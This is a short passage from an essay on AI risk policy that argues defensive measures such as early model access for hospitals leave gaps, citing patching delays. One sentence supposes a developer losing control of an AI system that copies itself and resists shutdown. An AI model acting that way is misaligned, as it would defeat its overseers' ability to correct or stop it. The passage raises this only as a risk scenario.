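It is also less useful against some dangers than others. A company can repair faulty software in hours, but a vaccine against a new virus takes longer to develop and distribute. If a developer lost control of a system that could copy itself and resist shutdown, better hospital computers would reduce only part of the damage. A society also cannot recover from a catastrophe that destroys the institutions it needs to rebuild.

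The slow organisational change on which Kapoor and colleagues base much of their argument also hinders defenders. A small hospital may take months to replace an old system, while a criminal group can try a new model on the day of its release. The early access in the June order could give defenders a head start, but only if they can use it. If a developer withholds a model for 30 days and the hospital needs 90 days to repair its systems, the hospital is still exposed for 60 days after release.
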